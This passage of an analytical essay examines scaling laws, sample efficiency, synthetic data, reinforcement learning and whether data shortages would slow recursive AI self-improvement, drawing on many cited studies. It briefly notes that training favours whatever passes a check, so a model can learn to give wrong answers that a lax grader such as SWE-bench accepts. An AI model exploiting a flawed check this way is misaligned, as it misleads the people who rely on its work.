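Multiplying n by ten adds ln 10 (2.30) to the numerator, which raises the fraction by 2.30/21.3, or about 11 percentage points. The table gives the average results of this calculation.

| Training examples | Questions the model can answer | Different facts it knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56% | 0.5 million |
| 10 million | 67% | 3.8 million |
| 100 million | 78% | 27 million |
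| 1 billion | 88% | 165 million |
| 10 billion | 97% | 660 million |

The right-hand column grows much faster than the middle one. A tenfold increase in examples multiplies the number of known facts by six to eight, until the list of facts begins to run out. Returns look logarithmic because most of the test questions are about common facts, which the model had already learned from fewer examples. Such a test is reasonable for a general assistant, but a researcher may need a single obscure result more than many familiar ones.

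Assuming that one sighting is enough shifts the curve but doesn't change its slope. If each fact took 1,000 sightings, the number of examples in every row of the table would be about 1,000 times larger, and a tenfold increase would still add about 11 points. A training method that cut the requirement from 1,000 sightings to one would give the gain of three tenfold increases at once.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) works out the general case for a program that memorises what it has seen and makes an error whenever the next item is new. If an item's frequency falls as 1/rank^(1+α), with α above zero, the error after n examples falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), a power law. An α of about 0.39 gives the exponent of 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit. The billion-fact example is the borderline case in which α is zero, and it needs a finite list because the frequencies would otherwise add up to infinity.

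If all m items are equally common, the program's error shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reaches the same two results for learners in general. Much of the diminishing return therefore comes from the data, and even a learner with a perfect memory would face it. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures a true cause of the observed scaling laws.

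Michaud and colleagues extend the idea from facts to skills. They suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. In a test with 500 artificial subtasks that appeared with unequal frequency, a small network learned each subtask rather suddenly once it had enough data, while its average error fell smoothly. They found tentative signs of a similar frequency pattern in real language models, although predicting most tokens seemed to depend on several quanta.

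The theory also predicts that the exponents in the scaling law satisfy b = a/(a+1). With a at about 0.35, b should be 0.26, which is close to the original 0.28 but well below the corrected 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how much longer training helps. The theory seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly but somewhat understate its size.

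Treating knowledge as a list of separate items works less well when one rule explains many examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data generated by rules that build on other rules, somewhat like a grammar. When the rules are equally common, a network can learn them all once the training set passes a certain size, so its learning curve is S-shaped. More data seems to help little below that size, but the gains are large around it.

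### Studies of rare facts and concepts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provided the classic evidence on facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the relevant training documents, meaning those that mention both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence, for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"). They tested language models whose training data was public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase.

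To test whether models do worse on rare questions simply because those questions are harder, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many of them, which suggests that the model had learned the answers from those documents. Rare questions also don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who could read background material did best on the rarest ones.

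Larger models recalled more rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer questions about them competitively from memory. Letting the model look up documents greatly reduced its need to have seen a fact many times, without requiring so many weights. AI systems that do research can also search the literature instead of remembering it.

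In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 34 models, of which 10 match images with captions and 24 generate images from text, on 4,029 concepts such as objects, places and activities. They counted how often each concept appeared in the five training datasets. Performance on a concept was higher by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in its frequency. The pattern persisted when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they used entirely artificial data. The models did well mainly on concepts that appeared often in their training data, although they had seemed able to recognise things they had never been trained on.

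Later work largely confirms the link between frequency and recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a language model with public training data, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalled it. For images, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the model CLIP recognised an object less reliably when it appeared beside something it was seldom paired with in the training captions. Accuracy differed by 18% between the most and least common pairings, and using a larger model helped only a little.

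*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether each of the 8,913 resulting references was real, accurate and relevant. Quality followed an S-shaped curve that was roughly straight only in the middle, where it rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic. The smallest models mostly invented references, whatever the topic. The best models levelled off on well-covered topics because they already got nearly everything right.

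DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. Their study is correlational, and they used publication counts because they could not see the models' training data.

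*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted made-up facts into the training text of small models and controlled how often each appeared. Accuracy rose quickly and roughly logarithmically over the first 300 appearances, then levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of ordinary text may make learning look slower than it is, because many documents mention the right people and places without stating the fact.

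How often a fact appears in the training data only partly explains whether a model learns it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that OLMo, when given a few examples, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models also forget some facts they have encountered more than 1,000 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. The models did about equally well on common facts but differed clearly on rare ones, so some models learn more than others from a few occurrences of a fact.

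These studies are strong evidence that factual recall improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, between a floor and a ceiling. They provide much less evidence about reasoning or programming, where a rule learned from some examples can apply to many others. AI research requires both kinds of ability, but AI systems can look up many of the facts they need.

### Choosing the examples

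All of these curves describe examples that arrive more or less at random. In the billion-fact example, a model trained on a billion random examples learns only 165 million facts, because most of the examples are repeats. If someone instead supplied each fact once, starting with the most common, the model would answer 68% of questions after a million examples. Reaching 68% with random examples would take more than 10 million.

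Perfect selection therefore cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 12 in this case. But each further tenfold increase in examples adds only 11 points, because the facts left to learn are also rare in the test. When frequencies fall faster than 1/rank, selection also makes the curve steeper. In Hutter's model, selection raises the exponent from α/(1+α) to α, so with an α of 0.39, halving the error takes 6 times as many examples instead of 12.

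Sorscher and colleagues show in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that selecting training examples can in theory make error fall exponentially with the number kept, provided there is a good way to rank examples by how much they would teach. In their tests on three standard image datasets, error fell faster than a power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that common methods of scoring examples work badly when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the theory predicts the largest gains.

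Selecting examples also requires a larger pool to choose from. It reduces the computing power needed for training, but it doesn't produce new text. Even so, it may account for a good deal of recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and suggests that most of that drop might come from better data rather than new algorithms.

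### How much less data people need

People are the main evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. The teenager knows far fewer facts than Llama 3 but can learn a new game or a new job from very little instruction.

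Children and language models may differ in how their learning changes with experience. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In Frank's model, children gather evidence about words from everything they hear, and an exponent κ describes how that evidence builds up with age. Each month of listening adds the same amount of evidence if κ is 1, and later months add more if κ is higher. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child uses a given word by more than 1,000, compared with 2 if κ were 1.

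Frank ran the same kind of analysis on small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed near 1. Each proportional increase in data removed a constant share of their remaining error, as scaling laws predict. Children may speed up because their brains mature, or because the words and grammar they already know help them work out new words. If the second explanation is right, a learner can escape diminishing returns by getting better at learning. But Frank's statistics can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the records depend on parents' reports.

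The comparison may not be fair, for several reasons. A child is born with a brain shaped by evolution, and also learns from seeing, hearing and touching. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) argues that the sensory explanation is unconvincing, since most sensory input is repetitive and people born blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. Children can also choose what to explore, which in theory can be far more efficient than learning from random examples, but the essay argues that they often choose badly, for instance by watching the same video hundreds of times.

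The same essay points out that trained networks do about as well as people in some narrow comparisons, such as learning to translate a language from a single grammar book. A model already trained on trillions of tokens can learn quite a lot from a few pages in its prompt. The main puzzle is why it needs so much text to reach that point.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* uses this gap to answer the data objection. It argues that AI systems that are very good at AI research could look for a learning method as efficient as a person's, and that with such a method, a few months of new data would be enough to learn most jobs. The human example is evidence that such a method can exist, but it doesn't show how hard the method is to find, and AI systems would have to find it while still learning inefficiently.

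### Measured gains in sample efficiency

A better training method shifts the whole curve, so the same amount of data gives a lower loss. Researchers usually express the size of the shift as a data multiple. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) starts from a curve for standard training, loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, with D in billions of tokens. On this curve, 200 million tokens give a loss of 3.77, and about a billion give 3.18. A new method that reaches 3.18 with 200 million tokens is therefore about five times as data-efficient.

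Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) achieved a gain of this size, which they estimate at 5.17 times, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how best to train a model when text is scarce but computing power is unlimited. Repeating the 200 million tokens many times made the model memorise them and do worse on new text. They prevented this by penalising large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The 5.17 figure is extrapolated to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, but training one small model to imitate eight kept most of the benefit of averaging. In further training on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion.

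By March 2026, the research group Q Labs had cut the training data needed to match a standard model by a factor of ten. In its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), ten models of 1.8 billion weights each, all trained on the same 100 million tokens, together matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. The work took a few weeks. Progress was probably this fast partly because developers had long been trying to save computing power rather than data.

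Progress is slower where people have already searched hard. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents tried to reduce the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a fixed loss. They could change the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and some related settings. After about 10,000 training runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, though they achieved it without human researchers and within two weeks.

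None of this shows that the leading companies' models have become much better at learning from scarce data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks it is unclear whether they have, and suspects that companies have mostly broadened and improved their training data. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress, including the 3- to 4-fold yearly gains collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, measure savings in computing power, which can occur without any reduction in the data a model needs.

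Making models bigger would not let them learn from as little data as people do either. In the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel calculates from the Chinchilla equation that even a model with infinitely many weights would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, it would need closer to a seventh. But that limit applies to one training method, and Kim and colleagues' results show that other methods reach a lower loss with the same amount of data.

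A tenfold gain in data efficiency raises a score as much as ten times the data would, which is 11 points in the billion-fact example. To keep the score rising steadily, AI researchers would have to find another tenfold gain for every further increase of the same size.

### Diminishing returns and human level in Go

AI can pass through the range of human ability quickly even when each further gain takes more effort than the last. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its rating rose steeply at first and then more and more slowly. But after three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky has used this example to argue the same point.

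In other fields as in Go, a scaling law describes how much a model improves with each tenfold increase in effective data, but not where people fall on the curve. If the gap between an average researcher and an excellent one is only as wide as one of these improvements, a single tenfold increase is enough to cross it. Someone who expects AI to stay near human level for a long time therefore needs a further argument, such as that the task leaves little room for improvement above the best people. Some sceptics argue this, and add that people with more resources could hold their own against a cleverer AI, just as a weaker Go player with enough handicap stones can beat a stronger one.

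Go is still a favourable case because its rules are fixed and a computer can determine the winner with certainty, whereas a research idea may take months to evaluate. AlphaGo Zero also never ran short of examples, because it generated every game it trained on. People designed its learning method, however, so it is an example of fast learning and not of recursive self-improvement.

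## Training data beyond what people have written

AlphaGo Zero could generate its own examples because a computer can score a game of Go. Language models first learned from text that people had already written, and the supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. This figure excludes low-quality text and allows for several training passes over the rest. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

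Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the central estimate of the stock of human-written text. In April 2024, training sets were growing by 200% a year and the internet by about 7%, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. At that rate, training sets would grow twentyfold in under three years, which fits the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. After that, if the stock grew by 7% a year, it would take 34 years to increase tenfold. If each equal gain requires ten times as much text, human writing alone would then support about one gain every 34 years.

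Forethought thinks a shortage of good internet data already slowed progress in 2025, but that new techniques, such as reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. The sceptical case therefore depends on how far data from other sources can replace human writing.

### Does human text limit a model to human level?

Some sceptics worry more about who wrote the training text than about how much of it there is. A language model learns to predict what people write, so a larger model should become a better imitator of people. A perfect predictor would continue a mediocre essay in a mediocre way. The training text includes work by the most capable people, and a model might extrapolate somewhat beyond them. But it includes nothing by a far more capable author, let alone one who grew up among people of similar ability and learned from textbooks they wrote.

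On this view, further progress requires the best available models to write a new training set the size of the internet, from which the next model learns. Suppose that making each generation k times as capable as the last takes a model k times as large. Each token then takes k times as much computation to produce, and by the Chinchilla scaling law, the larger model also needs about k times as many tokens. The computation needed to produce the training set therefore rises by a factor of k² each generation. If available computing power rises only by a factor of k, each generation takes k times as long as the one before. With k = 2 and a first generation of one year, the next three take two, four and eight years, so capability grows only linearly over time.

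The conclusion depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it rises by a factor of k² per generation, every generation takes equally long and growth is exponential, while a factor of k³ makes growth faster than exponential. The assumed factor of k is a guess about a late stage, when chips are close to their physical limits and most of the easy savings are gone.

The premise about imitation is also too strong. Predicting the results section of a physics paper requires some knowledge of physics as well as of how physicists write. Much of the best human text also took weeks to write and edit, so a model that writes equally well on its first attempt is already faster than any person. The argument is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer that no person has written.

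### Why a model learns nothing from its own unchecked output

Suppose a model answers a question at random, according to its own probabilities, and its developers then train it on that answer as if a person had written it. This training step makes the model more likely to give the same answer again. But averaged over all the answers the model might have given, these steps cancel out exactly.

Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and let p be the probability that the model gives the right one. Training adjusts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A step on a right answer raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and a step on a wrong answer lowers them in proportion to p. At p = 0.3, the right answer comes up 30% of the time and pushes up by 0.7, while the wrong one comes up 70% of the time and pushes down by 0.3:

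average push = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0

The same holds for any number of possible answers x and any set of weights. The slope of ln p(x) is the slope of p(x) divided by p(x), so weighting each answer by its probability gives:

average slope = Σ p(x) · slope of ln p(x) = Σ slope of p(x) = slope of Σ p(x) = slope of 1 = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

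A check that discards wrong answers removes the negative term, so the average push toward the right answer becomes p(1 − p), or 0.21 in the example. The model supplies only candidate answers, and all the new information comes from the check.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the average push towards right answers is p(1 − p)(a − b), which is positive whenever a is greater than b. But training favours whatever passes the check, so if one kind of wrong answer always gets through, the model will learn to give it.

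The formula also implies that the most useful problems are those the model solves half the time, because the push is largest there. The push is zero for problems the model always solves, because there is nothing to improve, and for problems it never solves, because no attempt passes the check.

### Model collapse and how to prevent it

Even when the average change is zero, individual training steps change the model at random. Suppose a model gives a particular answer once in 1,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 outputs will lack that answer 37% of the time, and a successor trained only on such a sample may never give it. If the answer is lost, later generations can't recover it from one another's outputs. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare material, and the decline in quality that comes with it, model collapse.

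Collapse is faster if developers set the model to favour its more likely outputs, as they often do. One such setting squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A model that assigns two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% then produces them 84% and 16% of the time. A successor that learns these proportions and uses the same setting produces them 97% and 3% of the time, and the next one 99.9% and 0.1%.

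The simplest protection is to keep the human data. Suppose developers begin with n human examples, add n AI-written ones each round and never discard any. In round k, the new examples make up 1/k of the total, so their random errors contribute only 1/k² as much variance as they would alone. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 1.65, the total variance is always less than 1.65 times that of the original human sample, however many rounds follow. If developers replace all the data each round, errors keep accumulating until only one answer is left.

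Keeping the old data stops the decline, but improving the model still requires a check. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often works less well in practice than a mixture with some human data.

### Self-play and self-made problems

In self-play, the rules of a game provide the check. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game. Before every move, it searches through continuations and usually finds a better move than the one its network first suggested. Training then teaches the network to suggest the better move without searching and to predict the winner from the position. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

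In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the system, so neither side keeps winning easily and the games stay close to the difficulty at which the system learns most. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training.

Language models can do something similar by making up their own problems. In *Recursive Improvement*, Kellogg describes a 2025 experiment in which a model repeatedly wrote problems slightly harder than the ones it had mastered, answered them and trained on the answers. One of the tasks was multiplication with ever larger numbers. When the researchers trained the model on every answer, accuracy stayed perfect for the first few rounds but had collapsed by round 10, because mistakes from one round became training data for the next. When they kept only the answers that won a majority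 vote, the model continued to improve.

Majority voting works well if the voters are usually right and make independent mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, if three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. With eleven such voters, it is right 99% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies helps less than adding independent voters would.

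Kellogg expects the method to raise scores on many benchmarks to the maximum without causing a singularity. The method requires problems whose difficulty can rise in small steps and whose answers are clearly right or wrong. The model must also already have some of the ability, or the first vote will select nothing useful.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the most important use of this principle in current models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure how the gains grow with computing power. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion weights made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and a program graded the answers. They measured progress on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

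The pass rate, or share of attempts that succeed, followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, M is the amount that achieves half the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For the best method, B was about 2, which gives 6% of the total gain at a quarter of M, 20% at half of M, 50% at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M. A curve fitted to the first half of the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, closely predicted the second half.

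The best method had a ceiling of a 61% pass rate, which depended on both the method and the model. In one version of the training method, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer was enough to raise the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. More training therefore brings smaller and smaller gains for a given model, method and set of problems, but research can still improve all three.

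The average push of p(1 − p) helps to explain the S shape. The push is about 0.01 when a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and shrinks again as the success rate nears 100%. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. At each step, they also left out problems on which all 16 attempts had succeeded or all had failed, because the model learned nothing from them.

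Some of the recent growth in reinforcement learning can't be repeated. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computation as pre-training, while OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. A company that starts at 3.75% can increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it uses as much computation as pre-training, which takes about one and a half generations at tenfold per model. Another tenfold increase after that would require a much larger total computing budget.

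The ceiling may also be hard to see in advance. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a logarithmic curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two curves were often almost identical. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one that added 5,000 coding problems began to level off.

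### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, reinforcement learning might just make it more reliable at what it can already do. Researchers test this by giving the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. They compare pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, with pass@1024, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024.

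Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@1024. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 200 attempts. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from about 25% to 45%, but its average pass@1024 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

This was the most common pattern when Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. However, on a planning task called BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) from 34% to 51%.

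To look for new solution methods, they compared the Qwen model's reasoning on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 responses to each question. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a much faster method. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model would never have used binary search. According to Cheng and colleagues' theory, reinforcement learning could produce all these results by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has.

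A model that learns to use its existing skills more often can still gain a new ability in practice. If it gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If practice on simpler problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way, by improving small steps until the model can combine them into long solutions.

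This makes the order of training important. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no learning signal from the problems that most need new reasoning, because it never solves them. A curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems can make some of them solvable. For recursive self-improvement, AI systems would have to keep supplying problems just beyond their successors' current ability, along with checks that remain reliable.

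### Synthetic text

AI systems can also write ordinary training text. In mathematics, a model can produce many solved problems and keep those that pass a check. Companies also train small, cheap models on the output of large ones. This passes abilities to the smaller models, but it doesn't by itself improve the best model.

A model can improve on itself by using extra thinking time. Suppose it answers a hard question well only after an hour of reasoning. Its developers discard the reasoning and train the next model to give the final answer immediately. That model can then spend its own hour on something harder. This process, called iterated distillation and amplification, works as long as slow answers are better than quick ones, so it can also be used on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. On those tasks, though, a model may train on confident mistakes, which make its later reasoning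 worse.

Extra thinking also takes computing power away from other research. Transformer reports some guesses that generating data already takes around 20% of AI companies' computing power.

### Forethought's case that data will not stop acceleration

Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks is the most detailed reply to these concerns. It divides the problem into the quantity, quality and coverage of data. More Wikipedia-style articles would add quantity, and better step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would improve quality. Coverage concerns skills missing from the data altogether. For example, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show how an analyst builds one.

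Forethought doesn't expect a shortage of data to slow an intelligence explosion, because better software achieves the same ability with less data and computation. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. If the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, there isn't enough computing power to train on vastly more data anyway.

Quality is a more serious problem. Most improvements so far have come from human knowledge, by filtering out bad text or paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. This method has a "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data that anyone can easily get from human experts or things they have made. To exceed that ceiling, AI systems must create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because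 it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Human experts already build training tasks they couldn't complete themselves.

Forethought calls the coverage problem the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A model that matched human researchers on the old design might fall behind them on the new one, because people can learn a new idea from far fewer examples. The company could address this by having AI systems write a large and varied body of material about the new technique, or by developing better ways to learn from little data.

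Forethought argues that both problems slow every step without slowing later steps more than earlier ones. In its example, an explosion would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the steps might take six months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

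### What happens if the handicap grows

In the growth equation, a constant handicap reduces c, which sets the overall pace, but does not change r. A handicap that grows as the software improves has the same effect as ideas becoming harder to find. If it rises in proportion to A^γ, the software's growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β−γ), and r falls from λ/β to λ/(β + γ). Progress stops accelerating once γ reaches λ − β.

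The table uses the earlier example with r = 1.5, in which each doubling of software efficiency takes 79% as long as the last. All three handicaps make the first doubling take 50% longer.

| Doubling | No handicap | Constant handicap | Handicap grows 10% per doubling | Handicap grows 40% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 9.5 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
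| 3rd | 7.6 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| 4th | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12 | 25 |
| 5th | 4.8 | 7.1 | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 40 months | 60 months | 70 months | 112 months |

Growth becomes exactly exponential if the handicap grows by 26% with each doubling, and slower than exponential if the handicap grows faster. In Forethought's example, the second step is four times as fast as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to remove the acceleration.

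Forethought argues that the handicap is constant because, above the ceiling, neither the first step nor the second can draw on better human data. That premise is true, but replacing the missing data could still take more effort at each step. If one improvement requires demonstrations that take a model ten times its normal thinking time, and the next requires twenty times, the handicap has doubled. The handicap may also rise if more advanced research takes longer to check.

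The paradigm tax is less likely to keep growing. It might rise over the first few inventions as human writing about AI goes out of date, but once all of that writing is obsolete, the tax can't rise further for this reason. By then, AI systems may also have better ways to learn new techniques. A temporary rise in the tax would delay acceleration for a while and then leave r as it was.

The effect could also go the other way. If improving data has been getting harder for years as its quality approaches the human ceiling, past growth rates already reflect that increasing difficulty. Passing the ceiling would then end the increase, and Forethought notes that r would be higher than past data suggest. It considers this less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling. Data bottlenecks add to the uncertainty about r because there are no measurements of how the difficulty changes above the ceiling,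 so choosing between these cases depends on reasoning about how data production works.

### Skills that nobody has written down

Forethought's argument about the handicap applies once AI systems can do AI research as well as people. Getting that far may require data that doesn't exist. Forethought acknowledges this risk, since there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material on how to choose a good research project. If reinforcement learning on one kind of task continues to help only a little with others, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research process.

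Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that both people and AI systems need practice to become good at most things, and that for most jobs the record of practice is missing. The internet contains much advice about running a company or winning a board game, but few step-by-step records of decisions and their results. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Greater sample efficiency doesn't help where there are no relevant examples. Programming is an exception to this lack of data, because the code on the internet is itself the product of the work.

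Simulated practice may not fill the gap either, because somebody has to judge the results. Reed points out that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic grading in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a check accepts many wrong answers, b is close to a, so the average push, p(1 − p)(a − b), is small.

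The essay mainly argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, though it accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves. In an interview with Transformer, Reed, formerly of the AI policy organisation GovAI, extended the objection to AI research itself, arguing that designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running huge computing clusters all depend on experience that people seldom write down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more delays, which could add several years to an AI takeoff.

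Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement-learning tasks for leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits how fast the company can build them. Skilled attackers have to design the tasks that teach a model to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack it), and few people are good enough. He said that companies produce "slop" when they hurry. Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field where they are meant to be competent.

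These informed judgements about current methods make a quick start to full automation less likely, but they are weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Forethought replies that people confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method has trained networks to master both games. A learning method that AI systems develop on digital tasks could therefore work for other jobs. An AI company can also observe its own research directly, so it has better access to data about AI research than about most other jobs.

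Researchers must keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising as the field changes, and a reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter suspected that AI systems can't do this until they learn about as efficiently as people. Progress might then not accelerate until AI systems have already made the breakthrough that acceleration is supposed to produce. Forethought answers that people would continue to do the parts of research for which there is little data, and that AI systems working without people could compensate for their weakness in those parts by checking their work constantly and by being much faster and more numerous. That is plausible for parts that are small or easy to check, but choosing a research direction may be a large task whose results are hard to check.

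Learning through practice in the physical world can be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero, as Transformer recounts. Both improved through repeated trial and correction, but the cars took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limited the speed of each round. In AI research, checking whether a program runs faster takes minutes, while testing a new training method may take months.

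## Training by gradient descent and the difficulty of editing a trained network

Even with ideal training data, a company can't write an improvement directly into a model. It has to train the model, and sceptics argue that this rules out rapid recursive self-improvement.

### Written code and learned weights

A traditional chess program might contain a line that sets the value of a knight at three pawns. A programmer who thinks this is too low can change the number and roughly predict the result. A neural network trained to play chess may evaluate knights very well, but it does so through many weights, each of which also affects other evaluations, so there is no single number to change.

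Reading the weights one by one would not help much. At one per second, a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years to read, and none of them is labeled. Gradient descent, rather than a person, set their values through adjustments that reduced the error.

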